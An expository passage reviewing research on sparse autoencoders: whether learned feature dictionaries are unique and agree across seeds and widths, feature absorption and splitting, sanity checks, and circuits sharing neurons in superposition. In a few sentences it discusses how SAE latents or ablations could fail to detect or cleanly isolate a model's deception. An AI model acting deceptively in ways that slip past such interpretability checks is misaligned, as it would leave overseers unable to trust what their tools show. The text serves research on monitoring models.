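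Some practical evidence suggests that learned dictionaries can converge. Garfinkle and Hillar note that various algorithms trained on different collections of photographs find similar striped, edge-like elements. They take this as a hint that the features of natural signals may be canonical in some sense.

### What sparse autoencoders can recover

A uniqueness theorem applies to any dictionary that describes the data sparsely and accurately enough, but it does not guarantee that training will find one. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn by reducing a loss, and they compute the strengths of their elements, usually called latents, in one step, much like the simple decoder that lost a feature in the 120-degree code.

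*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs that encode and decode with the same directions and whose loss is only the reconstruction error. The paper concludes that such an SAE fully recovers the true features only if those features are so rare that an input with any active feature almost always has just one. The true directions then achieve the lowest possible loss, provided that no two of them have a positive overlap.

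When several features are active, an SAE can return the wrong strengths even if its directions are right. Cui and colleagues considered the 120-degree code with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for which an SAE with the true directions returns 0.3, 0 and 0. They also trained SAEs on 200 artificial features in 20 dimensions. As the theory predicts, each latent responded to fewer features when the features were rarer.

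The positive result is narrower than it may seem because it assumes that no two feature directions overlap positively. A space of *m* dimensions has room for at most 2*m* such directions, so a 768-dimensional layer could have no more than 1,536 features. Cui and colleagues' own experiment, with ten features per dimension, exceeds that limit, though they note that SAEs that keep only the few strongest latents can tolerate some positive overlap.

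The best solution isn't always unique when there are as many latents as features, though Cui and colleagues also claim that it is. Suppose four features share a plane as two pairs of opposite directions, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which is another arrangement that toy networks learn, and the four latents are these directions rotated by 45 degrees. At the point (1, 0), the latents (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) each fire with strength 0.71, and together they rebuild (1, 0) exactly. The latents also rebuild every other point in the plane exactly, so the loss is zero even though no latent matches a feature. A penalty on total activity would favor the correct latents, because rebuilding (1, 0) takes 1.41 units of activity with the rotated latents and 1 with the correct latent.

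In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a wider family of methods, including transcoders, which approximate what a layer computes, and crosscoders, which are used to find features shared by several layers or models. When there are more latents than features, many solutions have zero loss, and some recover no true features. Here too, the analysis uses a loss with no sparsity penalty.

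Training can also stop before it reaches zero loss. Tang and colleagues showed that the problem is biconvex as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features. It is easy to find the best decoder for a fixed encoder, or the best encoder for a fixed decoder, but not the best pair. Their smallest example has two features and two latents. One latent responds to both features and rebuilds their average, while the other never fires. Small changes to the encoder or the decoder alone cannot improve this solution, although a perfect one exists.

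They then tested trained dictionaries with 16,000 latents each on artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was inactive about 99% of the time. A feature counted as recovered if the similarity between its direction and some latent's encoder direction was above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Features recovered |
|---|---|
| SAE that keeps only the strongest latents (TopK) | 84.9% |
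| Crosscoder | 56.4% |
| Transcoder | 23.6% |
| SAE with a plain ReLU | 0% |

The TopK result is encouraging because the test conditions were far outside those covered by Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee, with about ten features active at a time and a dictionary 16 times too large. But 1,000 features in 768 dimensions is only mild superposition. The low scores may exaggerate the failures, because this benchmark scores only the directions used to read features, and Garg and colleagues showed that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that represents it.

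According to Shi and colleagues, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a variant of the SAE recovers the true features if the activations follow an assumed statistical model. Tang and colleagues fixed some latents to already known directions, which raised the TopK score on the remaining features to 87.6%.

### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) offer the most direct argument for applying this theory to real networks. They assume that a set of hidden variables, such as whether a picture contains an elephant, generates the data. Identifiability theory then implies that a network trained to classify the data will represent those variables linearly. If the variables are sparse, compressed sensing can separate them. Since nobody knows the true variables, the last step is to check whether people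 can interpret the results.

The linear step requires that training reach the best possible solution, that every hidden variable matter for the task, and that different settings of the variables always give different activations. As the 120-degree code shows, a linear code with more variables than dimensions can meet the last requirement only if some settings never occur, so sparsity is a precondition for the argument.

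Klindt and colleagues tested whether representations add up by giving an image model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The activation vectors for the first two pictures added up to approximately the vector for the third. Across ten such examples, the sum resembled the combined picture's activations significantly more than a baseline did, while adding the raw pixels showed no such effect. This supports linearity but not uniqueness, because if one set of features adds up in this way, so does any linear mixture of those features.

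All of these results depend most on sparsity, which is hard to check independently. Cui and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 24,576 latents for 768 dimensions and exactly 32 latents active at a time. By the compressed-sensing formula, 32 may be few enough for a unique reading. But they chose that number, and it does not show how many features the model uses at once. If hundreds of weak features are active, the sparsest description could be unique and still leave most of them out.

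The theorems also assume one direction per feature. A feature that lies on a circle, like the days of the week, occupies a plane, and the theorems do not single out any pair of axes in that plane. Shi and colleagues cite evidence of multi-dimensional and curved features but conclude that this evidence does not show how common they are.

It is also an open question whether the noise in activations is low enough for these theorems to apply. "Noise" here includes everything in the activation vector that isn't a sum of a few features, and SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained. The maximum noise at which the answer is still unique depends on the true directions, which researchers are trying to find.

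Tang and colleagues came closest to a direct check in a trained network. They trained SAEs on the activations of CLIP, a model that links images to text, and used the average activation for each of 1,000 image categories as a stand-in for a true feature. A TopK SAE recovered none of these stand-ins by the 0.95 standard, but it recovered 24% of them after the researchers fixed 30 latents to known categories. The stand-ins are questionable, though, because an image category may well be a mixture of simpler features.

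Researchers can also test indirectly whether the theorems' conditions hold by comparing dictionaries trained on the same activations. If the conditions held and training worked well enough, two such dictionaries would be the same except for the order and scale of their latents. In practice, dictionaries often differ by more than this when researchers change the random seed or the number of latents, so either some of the conditions fail or training does not find the unique answer.

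## Whether learned feature dictionaries agree with one another

The disagreements between learned dictionaries are often large, and some of them come from nothing more than the random numbers that training starts with.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a list of latent strengths f, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximation of x:

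f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The b terms are constant offsets, and σ is a function such as the ReLU that sets many of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty on activity, often the sum of the strengths, and λ sets its weight. An SAE could lower this penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate, so training recipes usually fix each column's length at 1. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest latents on each input.

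The researcher therefore chooses the number of latents (the width) and, through λ or *k*, the number active at once. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. The average squared error fell with each increase in width, from 2.72 for the smallest SAE to 1.14 for the largest, so the error did not indicate a natural width at which to stop.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

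If a network had a canonical list of features and SAEs worked well, a small SAE would find part of the list and a larger one would find the same latents plus some new ones. Leask and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Similarity here is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
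2. If the highest similarity is below 0.7, call the latent novel. Otherwise, call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. If they carry information that the smaller SAE lacked, its error should fall.
4. Swap in the reconstruction latents in groups, each time removing the similar latents from the smaller SAE. Without the removal, the combined SAE would count the same information twice.

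Compared with the 768-latent SAE, the 1,536-latent SAE had 657 novel latents. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77, compared with 0.48 on other text. According to Shi and colleagues, adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by about 10%. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. The exact count of 657 is less meaningful because similarities vary continuously and the count depends on a cut-off chosen by judgement. For SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model, Leask and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.4.

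A small dictionary will predictably leave some features out. The reconstruction latents pose a bigger problem for the idea of a canonical list, because many of them were not the same as any latent in the smaller SAE. Some were narrower versions of one of its latents. Others resembled several, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

To see whether large SAEs learn such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description out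 of five. GPT-4o-mini was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in much the same directions as the latents of a small SAE trained directly on the network's activations.

This is good evidence that latents in large SAEs have interpretable parts, but weaker evidence about the network's own parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The test also used only the decoder's weights, without intervening on the network. If related features point in similar directions because they are related, a meta-SAE could find "scientist" inside "Einstein" even in a network that represents Einstein as a single unit. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several SAE widths and choose the one that suits the task.

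### Dictionaries from different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) kept the width, the data and the order of the data fixed and changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights.

Latents have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their latents first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so shared latents need not be identical, but the threshold is well above the similarity of two random directions in 768 dimensions, which is typically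 about 0.04.

| Model | Type of SAE | Latents | Shared with a second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Leask and colleagues) | ReLU | 3,072 | 94% |
| Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | TopK | about 32,000 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | TopK | about 131,000 | 30% |

Leask and colleagues used a more lenient test, counting a latent as matched if the other SAE had any similar decoder direction. This leniency probably explains little of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same percentage when they replaced their one-to-one pairing with nearest neighbours. The type and size of the SAE seem to matter more. On GPT-2, SAEs that penalise the sum of the latents' activation strengths agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did at the same level of sparsity. Among TopK SAEs, agreement fell as the number of latents or the number active at once increased, and it rose with longer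 training.

Training many SAEs and pooling their latents may not produce a full list of features. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This percentage fell slowly as seeds were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many of the latents without counterparts rarely fired. On average they were also harder to interpret, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE might never have learned that the model being studied represents country names in legal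 citations.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss, which has many local minima, so different starting points lead to different solutions. They suspect that TopK makes this worse because a latent drops abruptly to zero when it falls out of the top *k*.

### Why the objective splits and absorbs features

Some of these problems would remain even with a better optimiser, because the wrong dictionary sometimes has a lower loss than the correct one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A is for Absorption* for features that form a hierarchy. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a "starts with S" feature is active whenever a "short" feature is.

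Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for "short". Both have length 1, they are at right angles, and each feature has a strength of 1 when active. Now consider an SAE with two latents and no offsets. Its encoder directions are u₁ and u₂, its decoder directions are d₁ and d₂, and δ is any number from 0 to 1:

u₁ = w₁ − δw₂, u₂ = w₂

d₁ = w₁, d₂ = w₂ + δw₁

On any other word that starts with S, the activation vector is w₁. The latents have strengths 1 and 0, and the decoder returns w₁. On "short", the activation vector is w₁ + w₂. The strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns

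(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂.

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, so only the sparsity penalty can choose between them. If "short" appears with probability *p* and other S-words with probability *q*, the expected sum of the strengths is

p(2 − δ) + q.

With *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.20, this falls from 0.30 at δ = 0, where each latent matches a feature, to 0.25 at δ = 1. At δ = 1, the first latent responds to every S-word except "short", and the second, which responds to "short", has absorbed the starts-with-S feature for that word. When Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial features with these frequencies, the SAEs learned the absorbing solution. When the features fired independently, the SAEs recovered all of them correctly.

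In the proof, d₂ can grow longer than 1, which is usually not possible in real SAEs. Fixing its length weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. The second latent then has to fire at √(1 + δ²), so the total activity on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1.

This example does not involve superposition, since the two directions are at right angles and there are as many latents as features. The identifiability theorems do not rule out the example, because they apply only when strengths vary.

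Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. They ablated the "short" latent and measured how strongly the model preferred S as the first letter. Shi and colleagues report that this preference dropped by more than 6 logits, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, which confirms that this component caused the effect.

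"A is for Absorption" (Chanin et al., 2024) found some absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, though the tests covered only the first letters of words. It warns that absorption makes latents unreliable for detecting things like bias or deception. A latent that seemed to track deception might fail to activate on one kind of lie because a more specific latent had absorbed it.

Splitting one feature into many can also lower the loss. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) constructed 100-dimensional data with only two underlying features. They took a vector μ of length 2 and generated each point by adding random noise, with variance 1 in every dimension, to either μ or −μ. The natural dictionary has two latents, one for each sign.

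Makelov and colleagues compared the best two-latent dictionary with one of 1,000 latents whose directions they drew at random from the same kind of data. The larger dictionary had a lower loss at every penalty weight up to about 7. Above that, the two-latent SAE had no active latents on more than 98% of points anyway. More data would not change the result, because they did not fit the 1,000-latent dictionary to a particular sample and they estimated the loss for unlimited data.

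The size of the noise explains the splitting. A point's expected squared length is 104, of which μ contributes 4 and the noise contributes 100. Two latents along μ cannot fit the noise in the other 99 dimensions, whereas 1,000 latents can fit some of it. Makelov and colleagues saw similar splitting in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task, even though activations in a language model may contain much less pure noise. Their SAEs spread a binary feature, whether the repeated name comes first or second, over many latents with no clear interpretation.

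Making the dictionary smaller can cause a different error. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that an SAE with too few latents merges correlated features, which is called hedging.

An activation vector can have more than one explanation even when the dictionary is fixed. The point (2, 1) in the previous section had two exact descriptions, one using both axis directions and one using an axis and the diagonal, and neither was sparser. Researchers put such descriptions into words by replacing each latent with a label, and if the labels are imperfect, the two explanations may be largely unrelated. The SAE's encoder will output only one of the descriptions, but a different encoder trained for the same decoder might output the other.

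A further rule can break the tie. The strengths add up to 3 in the first description and 2.41 in the second, so a penalty on their sum favours the second. Another rule is to choose the description that takes the fewest bits to write down, which favours latents firing at their usual strengths. If the diagonal latent rarely fires at 1.41, this rule could favour the first description, so researchers still have to justify their choice of rule.

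### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to remove the incentive for absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The loss sums the errors of all these nested dictionaries.

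The "short" example shows why this helps. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent. On "short" it outputs (1 − δ)w₁, and its squared error is 1 + δ². Absorption did not raise the error when only the full dictionary counted, but now it does.

With about 40 latents active at a time, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average instead of three, but it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues infer that absorption results from short-sighted training objectives and is not a fundamental barrier.

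That seems right for absorption, but the method does not determine which features are the true ones. Shi and colleagues point out that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance without showing that the network uses it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also does not guarantee that the same features will reappear in another training run.

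*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) addresses the differences between runs by requiring each latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, so that it cannot drift into regions without data. To keep the computation manageable, the method averages over 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version also allows a small correction. On DINOv2, an image model, matched latents from different runs of the relaxed version had an average similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK SAEs. The two methods explained almost the same share of the variance.

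However, the runs may have agreed because they shared an initialisation. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, the averaging weights start from a fixed matrix and the correction starts at zero, so every run begins with an identical dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced the stability to this shared initialisation. When they initialised the runs independently, the archetypal constraint gave no advantage. A similar problem affects Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in it started from the same seed, which may have inflated the matches between latents across layers that an earlier study found.

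A 2025 position paper argued that interpretability researchers should prioritize feature consistency. Measuring it routinely would at least reveal which dictionaries depend on the random seed. But consistent features can still be inaccurate. If the loss favours absorption, two well-trained SAEs can both learn a "starts with S" latent that fails to activate on "short".

Another reply is that researchers should look for agreement between subspaces rather than individual directions. Two SAEs might agree on a subspace, such as a plane, while choosing different directions inside it. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) that estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded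 to rare surface features of the text, but together they occupied subspaces that did reappear.

According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) also found that dictionaries agreed better within the region for a single concept than overall. Some concepts, such as years, seem to lie along a curve, and an SAE covers the curve with many latents, each responding to one stretch of it. There is no obvious reason why two SAEs should divide the curve at the same points. For such concepts, the whole curve or the subspace that contains it is a better candidate for a functional unit than any one latent.

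### High scores from nearly random directions

Researchers often defend a dictionary as useful because its latents have clear meanings, detect known concepts and can change the model's behaviour. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this success depends on having learned the right directions. According to Shi and colleagues, one control SAE kept its decoder frozen at random values, another kept its encoder frozen, and a third could move its decoder directions only a limited distance from their random starting points. The rest of each SAE trained as usual.

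| Test on Gemma 2 2B | Controls | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well verbal descriptions predict a latent's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a known concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Two dictionaries can therefore both score well on these tests and have almost nothing in common, so we cannot use the scores to determine which is closer to the network's features. However, the controls were not wholly random. In the third kind, each direction had to keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, which still left 36% of its squared length free to change. The fully trained SAEs also had a clearer lead when the test allowed five latents per concept.

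Makelov and colleagues got a different result on indirect object identification. When they edited a few latents to try to change which name GPT-2 small predicted, SAEs with frozen random decoders did much worse than fully trained ones. Learned directions therefore matter for at least some causal tests.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Two popular types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the features, counting a feature as found if its similarity to some latent was at least 0.8. In the same setting, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 0.03%. These features lacked the hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs are designed to use, so a design that helps with one kind of structure can fail badly on another.

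### Unstable methods and indefinite features

The seed experiments alone cannot show that networks have no definite features. When two SAEs share only 30% of their latents, they still decompose the same activations from the same copy of Llama 3 8B, so the disagreement arises in training the SAEs. The artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues had definite features by construction, and some SAEs still missed nearly all of them.

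The network may have a definite set of features but far more of them than the SAE has latents, so each run learns a different sample. This would explain why some interpretable latents appear under only one seed. In the simplest version of this explanation, wider SAEs should overlap more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. A defender could reply that the extra latents go to rare features, which are the most numerous and the hardest to learn. That fits the finding that rarely active latents often lack counterparts, but it also makes the explanation harder to test.

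Paulo and Belrose prefer to see features as useful ways of dividing activation space into categories that researchers can divide further. The meta-SAE results fit this view, as do concepts that lie along a curve, for which the network may have a definite subspace but no definite set of directions within it. Neither rules out that a canonical list of features exists and SAEs are bad at finding it.

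Better evidence would come from how later layers respond to a direction. If they respond in a specific way to a change along one SAE's "deception" direction, and only weakly to a change along the nearest direction in a rival SAE, that is a reason to prefer the first direction, however often the second reappears across seeds. Until such tests are common, finding a latent for deception is more informative than failing to find one, because a researcher can intervene on a latent and see what changes, whereas its absence may only reflect the seed used to train the SAE.

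## How circuits can share neurons

Even a complete, undisputed list of features would not show which neurons carry out which task. A layer can store more features than it has neurons, and in theory it can compute more functions too. If it does, a circuit can perform a specific function while sharing every one of its neurons with other circuits.

### Storing features and computing with them

Most of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained only store features. Computing with features produces something new, such as whether two of them are both active. To study this, they also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the hidden neurons have to compute with the features as well as store them.

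A model could store features along overlapping directions in its residual stream and still give every MLP neuron a single function. A neuron's inputs would be hard to read, but each neuron would have a clear place in a circuit. In computation in superposition, however, a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, so the functions have to share neurons.

Computing with features also requires storing them in a way that meets a stricter standard. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that a linear probe can perfectly separate "on" from "off" for each of two features even when no MLP layer can make "both on" linearly separable. The gap between on and off can be too small for the next layer to use. They therefore count a feature as represented only if a linear readout is always within a fixed error ε of the correct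 value, 0 or 1.

### The universal AND

Hänni and colleagues' main example is a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. One neuron can do this for features x₁ and x₂, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. With one neuron per pair, *d* features require d(d − 1)/2 neurons, which is 499,500 for 1,000 features.

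Their construction needs far fewer neurons when *d* is large:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that it fires only if at least two of its features are on.
3. To read the gate for a pair, average the activations of all the neurons that connect to both features.

Any two of a neuron's features can make it fire, so the activation of a single neuron doesn't identify which pair is active. Averaging over the neurons that share a particular pair makes the signal much less ambiguous, because those neurons have few other features in common.

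A small example is easier to follow if the connections are evenly spaced instead of random. This example has 30 neurons and ten features, which form 45 pairs. Each neuron connects to four features, arranged so that any three features have exactly one neuron in common (a Steiner quadruple system). Any two features then have four neurons in common, so each pair's gate uses four neurons. Each neuron's four features form six pairs, so the neuron is part of six gates.

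Now turn on features A and B. The four neurons that connect to both output 1, and the other 26 output 0. The 45 gates give these readings:

| Gate | Number of gates | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A or B with a feature that is off | 16 | 0.25 |
| Two features that are off but share a neuron with both A and B | 4 | 0.25 |
| All other pairs | 24 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, all 45 gates give the right answer. But the code depends on sparsity, just as stored features do, because more active features cause more interference. If five features are on, a gate with only one active input also reads 1, and no fixed cut-off works for both cases.

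In the random version, each connection exists with probability p = (log d)²/√m, where *m* is the number of neurons. About p²m = (log d)⁴ neurons connect to both features of any given pair. If only one feature of the pair is on, each other active feature connects to a fraction *p* of these neurons and makes them fire wrongly, so with *k* active features the error is at most about kp. If both features are off, an error requires two other active features to connect to the same neuron, which is rarer still. A wider layer has a smaller *p* and so a smaller error, but each gate still averages over (log d)⁴ neurons.

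Hänni and colleagues proved that about (log d)⁸/ε² neurons are enough for a fixed number of active features. If the features arrive in superposition, the layer must first read them from overlapping directions, and it needs about √d/ε² neurons, up to powers of log d. As d grows, both expressions fall far below the number of pairs, but they are not very informative at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ d)⁸ is already about 25 billion for a million features.

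### What sharing costs

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found that computing with features takes far more neurons than storing them. A layer can store *N* sparse features in about log *N* neurons, but a network that computes *N* pairwise ANDs with all of its layers in superposition needs at least about √(*N* log *N*). For *N* = 1 million, these expressions come to about 20 and 4,500 neurons, ignoring constant factors.

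The lower bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of *N* ANDs, given the right weights. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must hold about N log N bits to tell all the lists apart. Two consecutive layers of *m* neurons have m² weights between them. If the number of bits per weight and the number of layers are fixed, m² must grow at least as fast as N log N.

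The same argument applies to a simpler task, putting features into a new order. There are 1,000! ways to order 1,000 features, so specifying one takes about 8,530 bits. At eight bits per weight, the network needs at least 1,067 weights, or one layer of 33 neurons. The bound also holds, with different constants, for networks that are wrong on a fixed minority of inputs.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit, with about √N log N neurons. For most gates, it assigns the output a random set of neurons and sends both inputs to that set. A bias of −1 keeps these neurons inactive unless both inputs are on. Features that take part in many gates would cause too much interference, so the design handles them separately. It also corrects the errors after each step so that several such computations can run in sequence.

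The universal AND computes about d²/2 gates with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log d. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which relies on counting the different lists of gates a network could be asked to compute. The universal AND always computes every pair in a fixed order, so there is only one list. Hänni and colleagues also leave the inputs and readouts out of their neuron count, whereas Adler and Shavit require everything to fit into the same narrow layers.

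These bounds apply to Boolean functions with very few active features. The upper bound assumes at most two, and extending it to *v* active features multiplies the number of neurons by about v2ᵛ log d. The lower bound is for an architecture that can handle every task in a family, so it does not determine how many neurons a particular trained model needs for its own tasks.

Much of the size requirement comes from making the gates share neurons. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave every gate its own neuron and asked only how many dimensions the stored features need. If *k* is tiny compared with *d*, about 2*k* log *d* dimensions are enough for every pairwise AND to be correct with high probability.

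### Packing small networks into a large one

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from single gates to whole networks. Suppose *T* small networks, each *s* neurons wide, do unrelated tasks. The large network has *m* neurons in each layer, fewer than the small networks have in total. At most *k* of the small networks are active on any input.

The construction copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network. Copies from different circuits may share a neuron, so two circuits that are active at once may both affect its value. The next layer recovers the original neuron's value by averaging its copies, so an error in one copy changes the result only slightly.

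Bushnaq and Mendel called this kind of error read-out interference. They found that it mattered less than read-in interference, in which each circuit picks up some of the others' activity as input because the circuits' activations also overlap in the residual stream. They estimated that the large network needs about *k* times as many parameters as all the small networks combined, up to logarithmic factors.

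Some of their mathematics was wrong, because the noise grew too quickly over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) fixes this with a different arrangement, in which no two small neurons share more than one large neuron. The weight matrix of each layer after the first is a sum with one term per circuit:

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T.

Here wₜ holds the weights of circuit *t*, Uₜ averages the copies to recover the circuit's activations, and Eₜ writes the results onto the next layer's copies. The corrected analysis has three error terms:

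- **Overlap error:** active circuits spill into other circuits through shared neurons. Its typical size, relative to the signal, is √(ks/m).
- **Propagation error:** inactive circuits process what has spilled into them, and some of the result returns to the active circuits. This starts in the second layer, where its typical size is √(kTs²/m²), and it grows with the square root of the depth. It depends on the total number of circuits because a circuit's weights are still there when the circuit is inactive.
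- **ReLU error:** interference switches a neuron on or off when it should not. This adds almost nothing to the other two.

Keeping the propagation error small, even in the worst case, limits the number of circuits to about

T ≈ m²/(k²s²),

again up to logarithmic factors. If every circuit had its own neurons, the limit would be m/s.

For example, a layer of 10,000 neurons has room for 1,000 separate circuits of ten neurons each. If circuits share neurons and five are active at a time, the formula allows up to 40,000, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the method with hand-coded weights and found that it worked while T(s/m)² stayed below 0.004. At that limit, the same layer could hold only 4,000 circuits. Sharing neurons would fit more circuits than keeping them separate only in layers more than 250 times as wide as a circuit, so the small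 networks in that test had little room for superposition.

The method also needs inactive circuits not to respond to small amounts of noise. Any neuron that lets a circuit's signal through also lets noise through, so *Circuits in Superposition 2* tentatively predicts that each circuit will use only a small fraction of the neurons, even in networks that work differently.

### Circuits without neurons of their own

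In these constructions, every circuit has definite weights and a definite function. But there can be more circuits than neurons, and every neuron can belong to several circuits, so there is no correct way to divide the neurons among the circuits.

A network can implement more distinct circuits than it has neurons, but not more than it has parameters. Bushnaq and Mendel call this limit "no superposition in parameter space". Since the network's weights are the sum of its circuits' weights, it might be possible to recover the circuits by splitting the weights. Attribution-based parameter decomposition aims to do this.

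This construction has a definite set of circuits partly because its designer started with a list of them. A commenter on the post asked what distinguishes two small networks in series from one larger network. Someone who had only the finished weights would face the same question, so the construction does not show that every trained network has one correct list of circuits.

Ablating a shared neuron affects every circuit that uses it. In the ten-feature example, removing one neuron lowers the correct reading of six gates from 1 to 0.75. Removing all four neurons of the A-and-B gate destroys that gate and lowers the readings of 20 others to 0.75. Those 20 gates still work when two features are active and the cut-off is 0.5. An ablation can therefore disable exactly one function even when other circuits also use each of the ablated neurons.

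The damage to the other circuits is also easy to miss. A researcher who tests only inputs with both A and B on will see four neurons that seem to compute only "A and B". If a model's deception circuit shared neurons in this way, testing only deceptive prompts could make those neurons seem to serve only deception. Ablating them might stop the deception but also weaken many unrelated abilities, each by too little to notice.

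### Whether training finds shared circuits

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. It can also be hard to tell whether a network uses a function that a probe can read from its activations. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND. The readout adds the activations of the neurons to which the two features connect with the same sign and subtracts those of the neurons to which they connect with opposite signs. A successful probe for an AND is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it or uses it.

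Some small networks learn to share neurons. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the universal AND and found dense circuits, whereas the proofs rely on weights that are mostly zero. Shi and colleagues describe another study, which trained networks on a chosen set of ANDs and found signs of Adler and Shavit's method, in which both inputs are sent to a set of neurons assigned to the output. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a small ReLU network to mark a few tokens from a large vocabulary. The network gave each token a sparse pattern over shared neurons, but Gibson has no complete explanation of how it works.

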